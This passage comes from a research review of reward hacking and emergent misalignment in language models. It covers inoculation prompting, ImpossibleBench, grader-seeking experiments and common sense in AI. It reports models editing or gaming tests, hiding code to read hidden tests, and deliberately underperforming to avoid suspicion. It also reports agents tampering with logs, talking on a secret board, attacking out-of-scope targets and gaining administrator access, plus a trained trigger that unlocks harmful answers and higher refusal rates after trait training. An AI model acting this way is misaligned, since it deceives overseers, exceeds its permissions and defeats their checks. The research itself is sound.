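The good examples removed nearly all the misconduct from ordinary conversation, but much of it remained when something in the prompt resembled the bad examples. Adding the good examples after the bad ones worked no better. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a question contained cues from programming. More varied training may therefore teach a model when to use each habit instead of replacing the bad one.

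### Good conduct in 5 percent of the training

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good habits can also spread. They replaced 5 percent of an ordinary mixture of reinforcement learning tasks with conversations that each tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering.

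In one conversation, a user has 50 minutes before important visitors tour a warehouse, and the director wants the status lights on its 620 robots to look brighter. This would require updating the robots' software while most of them are working. Under the grader's criteria, a plan scores well if it avoids the update where possible, or tries it on a few robots at their chargers, and states the remaining risk plainly. A plan that simply updates every robot would do what the user asked but score badly.

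On new conversations of this kind, the model's average score rose to 0.61, compared with 0.41 for a model given the same amount of training without the special conversations. The researchers then tested both models on 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. The difference was statistically significant on 33 evaluations, including 3 on which the trait-trained model did worse.

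Some of these evaluations resemble the training conversations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the 5 percent to test how far the effect reached.

| Content of the 5 percent | What it rewarded | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| All fields except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
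| All fields | Beneficial traits | Significantly better on 7 of 10 selected evaluations |
| All fields | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on the same 10 |

The model trained only on health conversations also hacked less on impossible programming tasks, scoring 0.40 for avoiding hacks, compared with 0.14 after ordinary training. Health advice and programming have little in common on the surface, so the model can't have learned this simply by copying answers. The conversations had no significant effect when the reward was for something else (last two rows of the table), so they were not enough on their own.

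Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. In the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for refusals, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.2 percent after ordinary training. In everyday conversations, its refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. When the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

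That average includes seven tests of the traits the model was trained on, where the gain was about 0.20. On the other 13 tests the average gain was about 0.06, and two of those, which measured scheming and deception in the model's written reasoning, showed almost no gain. In a separate analysis of impossible programming tasks, both models had nearly the same rate of misconduct, at 49.7 and 47.3 percent. The evidence that a good habit spread is therefore much stronger for some kinds of conduct than for others.

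The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the evaluations used requests from real users, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The graders used in training may also have had some of the same biases as those used in the evaluations, such as favouring cautious answers.

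### When rewards work against a trained character

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether good habits survive when later training rewards the opposite. They used character training, which teaches a model to consistently follow a written description of its rules or values. They wrote rules for gpt-oss-20b to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. They added the last two because the model had no such preferences beforehand, which made it easy to measure whether the training worked.

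The model trained first on documents about these rules, then on answers it had given when shown the rules, and finally through reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it followed them. By the end, it nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. It also hacked less than the original model on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, which are mostly ordinary writing.

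The researchers then trained these models on the hackable programming tasks, and the models learned to hack too. On impossible programming tasks, one version's hack rate reached 52 percent and another's reached 13 percent, compared with 38 percent for the original model after the same training. These two versions had the same rules but different reasons for them, and their hack rates differed no more than those of repeated runs. When the researchers used bug-fixing tasks with protected tests instead, the rates were only 0.5 and 6.4 percent.

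Training models on questions about the rules at the same time reduced hacking on other written tasks, but not on programming tasks, which directly rewarded it. In one variation, answers to these questions, including questions about the rule against gaming evaluations, made up about a quarter of the text the models produced in training. The models hacked on 26 and 24 percent of the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, compared with 37 percent when ordinary conversations replaced the questions. They hacked just as much as before on impossible programming tasks.

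This is compatible with OpenAI's results. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their conversations into ordinary training, whereas Khursheed and colleagues made every programming task hackable. A habit learned elsewhere may guide a model on tasks where training hasn't rewarded the opposite, but not on tasks where training directly rewards cheating. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and trained only a limited set of weights added to it, and their questions about the rules didn't involve programming.

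The researchers also rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60 percent by then and nearly caught up after 120 steps. Their trained rules were still present in their reasoning, but they had learned to argue around them. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in only 34 percent of its harmful answers.

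### Choosing among characters

If a model trained on insecure code starts praising Nazis, it can't have learned this from the code itself. The main explanation is that it could already imitate many kinds of people, because its original training taught it to continue their writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call this the persona selection model. On their account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and changes to that character affect everything the model does.

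Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(answers | character) × P(character).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are 10,000 to 1 that a programmer is helpful rather than malicious, but a malicious one is 50 times as likely to put an unrequested security flaw into a program. After one such flaw, the odds are 200 to 1 that the programmer is helpful. After three, they are about 12 to 1 that the programmer is malicious, and a malicious character would probably give bad medical advice too. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security lesson, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it, so the odds would not have changed. Training adjusts weights instead of calculating odds, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

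The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening these patterns made models misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found that training on bad advice weakened patterns associated with explaining things and giving advice, and that restoring them corrected the model's behaviour.

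Jagadeesh and colleagues also point to the timing in MacDiarmid's experiment. The models had first been trained on facts about reward hacks, and they began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same point in training as they learned to exploit the reward. This timing is consistent with a change in the models' character, but the two behaviors may have separate causes.

If one character shaped most of a model's behaviour, models that did well on one test of good behaviour should do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.11, compared with roughly zero expected by chance. A single common factor explained 28 percent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. There does seem to be a common factor, but most of the differences between models had other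 causes.

In their summary for OpenAI's blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training can also affect how firmly a character is fixed in a model. They trained models to give bad medical advice, then tested them outside medicine. Scores on three broader evaluations fell by 0.07 to 0.16 for a trait-trained model and by 0.27 to 0.46 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

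Some results don't fit the idea of a single character well. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained behaved like one character in ordinary conversation and like another when a question mentioned the sea. Allowing for these "conditional personas", as the researchers call them, keeps the hypothesis consistent with the evidence but weakens its predictions, because one must know in advance which details will bring out which character.

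In Khursheed and colleagues' study, the models' habits didn't all change together either. In one version of the rules, every rule, including the preference for certain cheeses, followed from loyalty to America. Later training often weakened the models' preference for America but left their cheese preferences mostly intact. Giving a reason for the rules made little difference to how well they lasted. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted the harmful mathematics problems about as well as models trained with it, so the rule can't explain their resistance.

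A model might also carry something simpler than a character from one task to another, such as a habit of checking whether claims are true. That habit may improve its medical advice and also help it notice that its program doesn't solve the problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of their evaluations may depend on a common tendency towards honesty. Improving such a skill or habit could affect the model's work in many fields without changing everything else about the model.

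### What changes when the instruction permits the hack

If what a model learns from an answer depends on what the answer implies about the situation, changing the instruction should change what the model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by keeping the training answers the same and adding an instruction that asked for the bad behaviour. They then tested the model without that instruction.

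In their programming experiment, they trained Qwen 2, a model with 7 billion weights, only on hacks, which returned the value that one visible test expected and failed on other inputs. When the examples came with an ordinary instruction, the model learned to hack. When the instruction asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model hacked less and solved more problems correctly. Two of the four instructions they tried made it better at the problems than it had been before training, even though it had seen no honest solutions. It presumably learned from the hacks how to write valid programs and follow instructions.

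Unrelated instructions, such as not to write any code in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit came from the content of the instruction and not just from using different instructions in training and testing.

In another experiment, the training examples showed a user giving a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model praising the user and agreeing. The model learned to agree with wrong answers as well. Telling the model during training that the user was correct usually reduced this habit. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less in later tests, but most didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. Each kind of instruction mainly reduced the habit it gave the model a reason for.

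These results help explain why the reward alone doesn't determine which habits spread. Suppose the household robot's owner tells it to push everything behind the sofa because guests are at the door. The robot does so and earns a point for obeying her. If she had instead asked it to take the rubbish out, and it hid the rubbish behind the sofa, it would earn the same point for the same movements, but only by ignoring what she wanted. Training on many tasks where ignoring her earns the point could teach the robot to ignore her elsewhere, while training on many where obeying her earns it need not.

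Inoculation may work for a simpler reason. If an instruction already makes the model hack, the training examples match what the model does under that instruction, so training changes its weights less. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this. On this account, an instruction's meaning matters only because it affects what the model does before training.

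The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues tested the method only on models trained to imitate examples, but later experiments have used reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar instruction to reduce the wider misconduct of their reward-hacking models. Khalifa and colleagues nearly eliminated hacking in the number puzzle, but early in training the model also became worse at solving the puzzle, and it recovered only partly. Its ability to solve the puzzle held up better when they removed the hacks from the original examples or reduced the reward for them.

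Permission to hack may also have to be part of the task itself to prevent wider misconduct. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study by Jose and Stastny (2026), who trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still misbehaved more widely once they learned to hack. If the persona explanation were complete, one might have expected such documents to make hacking compatible with a good character. The models may have learned to repeat what the documents said without applying it to the programming tasks.

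After inoculation, a model can also still show the bad habit when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Earlier researchers had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when they added similar mentions of education to the test questions. In other experiments, harmless instructions in a similar form brought back misconduct, and so did instructions with the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own answers reduced this but didn't eliminate it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a possible remedy, which is to put the instruction permitting the bad behavior back in the prompt after inoculation and train the model to answer as it would without it.

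The finding about opposite instructions suggests that models may partly respond to the form of an instruction instead of its meaning. Khursheed and colleagues found more sensitivity to meaning in a small experiment with the original gpt-oss-20b. They rewarded the model for answering harmful requests only when the user first claimed to be one of its graders and to prefer full answers. After training, it gave harmful answers to 96 percent of requests with this claim and fewer than 1 percent without it. Paraphrasing the claim also worked, but denying it worked less well.

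In 94 percent of those harmful answers, the model's reasoning included the grader's preference as a reason to answer. This is close to the goal Cotra fears, which is to do whatever raters will score highly. However, the researchers trained only one model this way, and the user's message explicitly mentioned the grader and the scoring. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to act on what a grader wants, but not that a model would form this goal when its tasks include no information about who is scoring them.

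## When a model knows what was intended, does it act on it?

When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, the model still refused nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly, so the training evidently hadn't erased what it had learned about which requests its designers wanted it to refuse. Training on many tasks could likewise make a model better at working out what people want without making it more likely to do it.

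### Why understanding may not be enough

This worry is older than today's language models. In the early 2010s, some people argued that an intelligent machine would almost automatically be safe. They reasoned that a machine that couldn't see that "make people happy" doesn't mean "put everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs" would be too stupid to be dangerous. A smarter machine would understand the request, so people could simply ask it to do what they meant.

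Critics replied in 2013 that a machine could understand a wish perfectly and still grant it badly, because it has no motive to fulfil it. Such a machine need not be stupid, weak or hostile. It could use its knowledge of people to predict what they will do, and might even predict that its programmers would regret how they had built it, yet carry on anyway.

This argument depended heavily on the order of events. Programmers would have to write the machine's goals early, when it understood little and they had an imperfect grasp of what they wanted. By the time the machine was clever enough to see their mistake, it would use the mistaken goals to decide whether to correct them.

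Language models partly reverse that order. They learn a lot about people from text before anyone trains them on rewards, so designers can refer to "what the user means" without defining it. A later objection, which seems fair, was that the 2013 argument assumed hand-written goals and should have concluded only that a capable machine *might* not care. But a grader still determines which of a language model's actions earn reward, and when the grader's judgement differs from the user's, training reinforces what the grader rewards.

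### Tests that contradict the instruction

Suppose the household robot's owner asks it to empty the bin, but the sensor is wired backwards and gives a point only when the bin is full. If the robot earns the point, it can't have done what she asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built programming tasks that work the same way. They took 103 programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written instructions.

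Some versions changed one expected result. In one problem, for example, the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. Other versions added a test that conflicted with an existing one, so no ordinary program could pass both. For the software repairs, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original repair still passed.

The models could read and edit the tests, but the instructions prohibited editing. The strictest instructions also told the models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, rather than adapt their program to the test. The table shows how often models passed when the tests conflicted with each other.

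| Model and tasks | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with an option to hand the task to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, programming problems | 92% | 1% | – |
| o3, programming problems | over 85% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, software repairs | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% | much smaller fall than for GPT-5 and o3 |

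The loosest instructions asked the models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. No solution could do both, so a model that chose the tests was still following one of its instructions. The strict instructions removed this conflict. Under them, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the programming problems but still cheated on more than half of the software repairs.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less there when they had the option to hand over the task. Normally, a model that stopped and explained the problem would learn that its submission had failed and get another turn. With the option, it could report an error and end the task immediately. Since this reduced cheating, both models must often have been able to recognise that something was wrong. Some of their cheating without the option may have come from being told repeatedly to try again.

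Their methods also suggest that they had detected the contradiction. When a test required one value to equal two different words, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any word. In another task, o3 made two objects unequal at first and equal after a later comparison. These are unlikely to be misreadings of the task, because nobody would want such behaviour in working software.

Editing the tests is harder to interpret. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did this in more than 79 percent of their successful cheats on repairs with conflicting tests. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty test and explained why the original condition was wrong. This broke an explicit rule, but the correction was right, and the user might well have been pleased with the resulting program. A pass therefore always shows that a model broke an instruction, but it does not necessarily show that the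 model cared more about passing the test than about the user's purpose.

### When nobody states the goal

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, made the task harder by not telling models the goal. They turned the *AI Safety Gridworlds* puzzles into text and told each model only what the grid looked like and which moves it could make. They then compared the visible reward with a hidden score that measured how well the model did what the designer wanted.

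One puzzle is a small version of the boat race, which rewards stepping onto arrow squares but is meant to encourage laps. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, noted this in its reasoning, and continued. Its hidden score was 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model without extended reasoning, scored −9.1, but it scored 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

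Çağatan and Zhao conclude that missing instructions weren't the main problem, because the Thinking model did better without any. But stating the goal closed about 54 percent of the gap between the two Qwen models, and the rest may reflect how well each could plan a route. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the Instruct model knew what the designer wanted and ignored it.

In another puzzle, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent never to take it. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that understood the rule and cared only about its score would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present, so these models probably hadn't worked out that it was forbidden.

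A model can also do what its designer wanted without understanding why. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, close to the maximum, by walking onto the square that could shut it down. It had mistaken the square for an object to collect.

The researchers also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion weights reached a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never tried the laps that would have earned more. A model could have behaved this way by repeating whatever worked early on, without having considered the designer's wishes and rejected them.

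### Cheating in newer models

Models sometimes cheat even when asked not to, which suggests that failing to realise people would object isn't the main reason they do it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. With the original prompt, 80 percent of attempts involved reward hacking. Adding "please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent, and a request to use only methods that the designer had probably intended raised it to 95 percent. A request to avoid shortcuts because the work would help Alzheimer's research lowered it to 70 percent.

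All these rates are multiples of 5 percent, so each could come from as few as 20 attempts. In that case, 80 and 95 percent would differ by only three attempts. The rates still show that such requests made little difference. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because they specified what to do when a test was wrong, whereas "do not cheat" does not define cheating. The experiments used different tasks, though, so this is only a possible explanation.

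By June 2026, cheating was making it hard to measure what a leading model could do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable.

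GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

Concealment is stronger evidence that a model knows people would object. OpenAI told METR about incidents of this kind, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a similar case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look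 suspicious if anyone checks".

The largest known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents were working in separate, closed environments on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on all its tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, including by tampering with logs. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

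Khursheed and colleagues report that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. If so, the agents recognised the limit and crossed it anyway. In another incident that year, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. It may have believed this, or it may have adopted the argument so that it could continue. An investigator could not distinguish the two incidents from the attacks alone.

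OpenAI may also have strengthened this behaviour by accident. Rogero writes that for two months OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI noticed only after a crash in early July. It then removed the models' access and fixed the flaws they had used, but continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

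### Confusion, habit or pursuit of the score

The robot with the backwards sensor might leave the bin full for several reasons. It might not know whether the owner's request or the sensor takes priority. It might think the sensor shows what she really wants, just as a programmer might treat a project's tests as a more exact statement of the requirements than a hurried description. It might have learned a habit of doing whatever turns on the light, without having any goal. Or it might know exactly what she wants but prefer to earn the point.

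Programmers do often treat tests this way. One repair in *ImpossibleBench* involved replacing some outdated setting names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority when both old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the old name and defended this as "backward compatibility", a common reason for leaving old features in place. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Their automated monitor accepted the explanation.

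A similar doubt applies to a June 2026 study by the software company Cursor, which Rogero cites. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63 percent of its successful repairs on one test. Looking up solutions spoils a test of problem-solving, but someone who just wanted the software repaired might be glad the model had found a published fix.

We can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, such as how clearly we say which instruction takes priority or what the model believes about its grader.

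| Explanation | If the instructions clearly outrank the test | If the model believes the grader now rewards the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| It is unsure what takes priority | Cheating nearly stops | Little change once the instructions are clear |
| It takes the test as the specification | Cheating falls if the instructions say the test may be wrong | Little change if it knows that the user disagrees with the grader |
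| It has a fixed habit | Little change | Little change |
| It wants the highest score | Cheating falls if it thinks the grader checks obedience | It does the opposite |

The first of these changes can't show on its own why GPT-5 fell from 92 to 1 percent. Clear instructions might have resolved its confusion. But if the model was aiming for the highest score, it might have taken the strict instructions as a hint about how it would be graded. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

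### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment of this kind. They changed models' beliefs about what the grader prefers by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Telling a model the grader's preferences directly doesn't work well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users.

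They trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and company leaders who wanted double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The type of quotation mark doesn't affect what the code does, so a model has little reason to favour either except to please someone. The documents had to give the grader and the leaders opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models had assumed that one authority's preference was shared by the others.

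The measure is the difference in log-odds,

Δ = log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)),

where *R*₁ is how often the model chooses a style when it believes the grader wants it and the leaders don't, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the company's leaders or users. It identified the right authority for the first two in all four sets of coding tasks, but for the user-pleasing model it did so clearly in only one.

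Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others.

They also tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

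| Version of o3 | Believes grader wants the task finished, leaders want honesty | Believes grader wants honesty, leaders want the task finished | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain its results. Confusion about what the leaders wanted is also unlikely to explain its behavior in one published example. The model recalled that the leaders treated a broken commitment as a serious failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

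The result may not apply to the o3 that people used, because these versions had no safety training. The invented documents may also have made the grader easier to remember than the leaders, although the researchers tried to keep the two sets similar. But training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a comparable effect. Changing what the grader supposedly wanted shifted one of its coding choices by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

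Højmark and colleagues argue, as Cotra does, that a wider range of training tasks isn't enough to remove this tendency, because the tendency need not lower the model's reward. Their experiment measures how strongly beliefs about the grader affect a model. It doesn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

Reminding a model of its rules may not help much either. Khursheed and colleagues showed the written rules again to models they had rewarded for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. In another trial, they began the model's reasoning with a reminder of the rules. Neither method brought the rate of harmful answers close to what it was before this training, so forgetting the rules was probably not the main problem.

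### What a fall in cheating would mean

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. Rogero also cites a third study that found more capable models cheat less. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Another benchmark that Rogero describes showed that models that behave well on ordinary tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A low cheating rate on familiar tests could therefore mean only that the tests have become too easy.

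METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. OpenAI hadn't trained the model against its written reasoning, which would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents the company reported. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders who test a model before release can't check this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

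Researchers with that access can look for knowledge that a model doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that weren't. When Anthropic suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so it had been using its knowledge of the grader. Researchers could usefully do the same with the activity that represents what the user wants, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as much.

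## How does task diversity differ from common sense?

A model can act on a user's unstated wishes only if it knows enough about people to guess them. It might learn this from varied training tasks or elsewhere, and a great deal of varied training may teach it nothing about people. OpenAI used the phrase "common sense" reward for what its boat-racing agent might learn from varied games, which makes it easy to confuse the training with what people hope it will produce.

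### What each term describes

Task diversity is a property of a set of training tasks, and it depends on what the tasks are meant to teach. Kitchens with the bin in different places are diverse for teaching a robot to find bins, but they have no diversity for teaching it how to treat pets if none of them contains an animal. We could check this by inspecting the kitchens before any robot had trained in them.

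Common sense is an agent's background knowledge of how things work and what people usually want, which it can apply to cases that its training didn't cover. To find out whether an agent has common sense, we have to give it an unfamiliar case and watch what it does, because we can't tell from a list of its training tasks.

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that people could improve just by telling it facts and what they wanted. He wrote that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. By this definition, a robot with common sense whose owner mentions that the bin bag is leaking would conclude that it shouldn't carry the bag across the carpet. McCarthy saw this as an advantage of stating facts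 over giving orders, because the program can combine a fact with everything else it knows, while someone writing a list of orders has to assume that it knows nothing.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, described how much such a program would have to know. Their examples include whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin, and why a film producer who finds a horse's head in his bed should feel threatened. They suspected that much of the difficulty comes from rare cases. Each is so unusual that hardly anyone would write it down, but together they make up a large share of what an agent will meet. Collecting facts by hand hadn't solved this problem. The Cyc project began doing so in 1984, and its 2012 public version contained about two million facts, most of them only about which categories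 things belong to.

A larger collection might not have helped much. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for practical goals, and argue that knowing a vast number of everyday facts isn't the same thing. They say people follow routines most of the day and turn to common sense when something unexpected interrupts them. An agent therefore has to recognise when its routine no longer fits, and then find the knowledge that bears on the problem.

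Glazer and colleagues quote a dictionary definition of common sense as practical "knowledge and judgment", but their method learns a reward. A reward can express a norm, such as that broken vases are bad, without containing the knowledge that vases break when they fall. An agent needs the norm to have a reason to prevent the breakage, and the knowledge to predict it and know how to prevent it.

### Four agents

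An agent can have varied training without common sense, common sense with very little task training, or neither.

| Agent | Tasks it trained on | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Player of many games | A huge variety | Nothing about people's lives |
| Language model tuned on 1,000 examples | Few, but varied | Broad, from reading text |
| Program that infers a person's goal | None | Narrow, written in by researchers |
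| Boat-racing agent | One | None |

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that DeepMind's game-playing XLand agents could cope with unfamiliar games and, with a little further training, adapt quickly to very different tasks. Their training was diverse by any reasonable measure. But nobody in XLand had a home, a pet or an unstated wish, so the agents could not have learned about such things there, however long they played.

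In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a language model with 65 billion weights that had only learned to predict text, and tuned it on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. People judged the tuned model, also called LIMA, to be at least as good as GPT-4 in 43 percent of comparisons. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA could advise a parent whose clever daughter found other children boring, and it could write a comedy routine about an electricity company, although no training example resembled that request. Adding 30 conversations to the examples raised its share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45 to 76 percent. A thousand examples can't teach a model this much about people, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that it had learned almost all of this from text, and that tuning mainly taught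 it a style of answering. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Variety still mattered. In a test with a smaller model, training on 2,000 examples from a forum with many kinds of question worked better than training on 2,000 from a site where every question begins with "how to", though the two sources may differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the forum did not improve the results further.

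Later work has weakened the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of a model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84 percent of comparisons, presumably because they read more like a helpful assistant's. Judges' preferences, which were also LIMA's main evidence, can therefore reflect an answer's style more than its content. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples were enough to teach the format, while reasoning kept improving with thousands.

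LIMA also had trouble applying what it had learned from its training text. Thirteen of its training examples showed how to turn down a harmful request, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious requests. It did worse when the malice was only implied. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural", the model recommended a drug and described its side effects. Training text broad enough to cover those side effects very probably also included the idea that people shouldn't drug their neighbours' dogs.

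The program that infers goals trained on no tasks at all. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, gave it a list of possible goals, a description of what each action does, and a model of how people plan. The method is called inverse planning, because the program works backwards from someone's actions to the goal behind them:

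P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, way of planning) × P(goal).

The program assumes that people plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. It also assumes that they don't always consider the best option first. When they think through a plan, they consider a next step with a probability proportional to

exp(−*f*/γ),

where *f* is the estimated total cost of a plan that includes the step and γ is how erratic their thinking is. If two steps lead to plans costing 5 and 7, a person with γ = 1 is about 7 times as likely to consider the cheaper one, and a person with γ = 4 only 1.6 times as likely.

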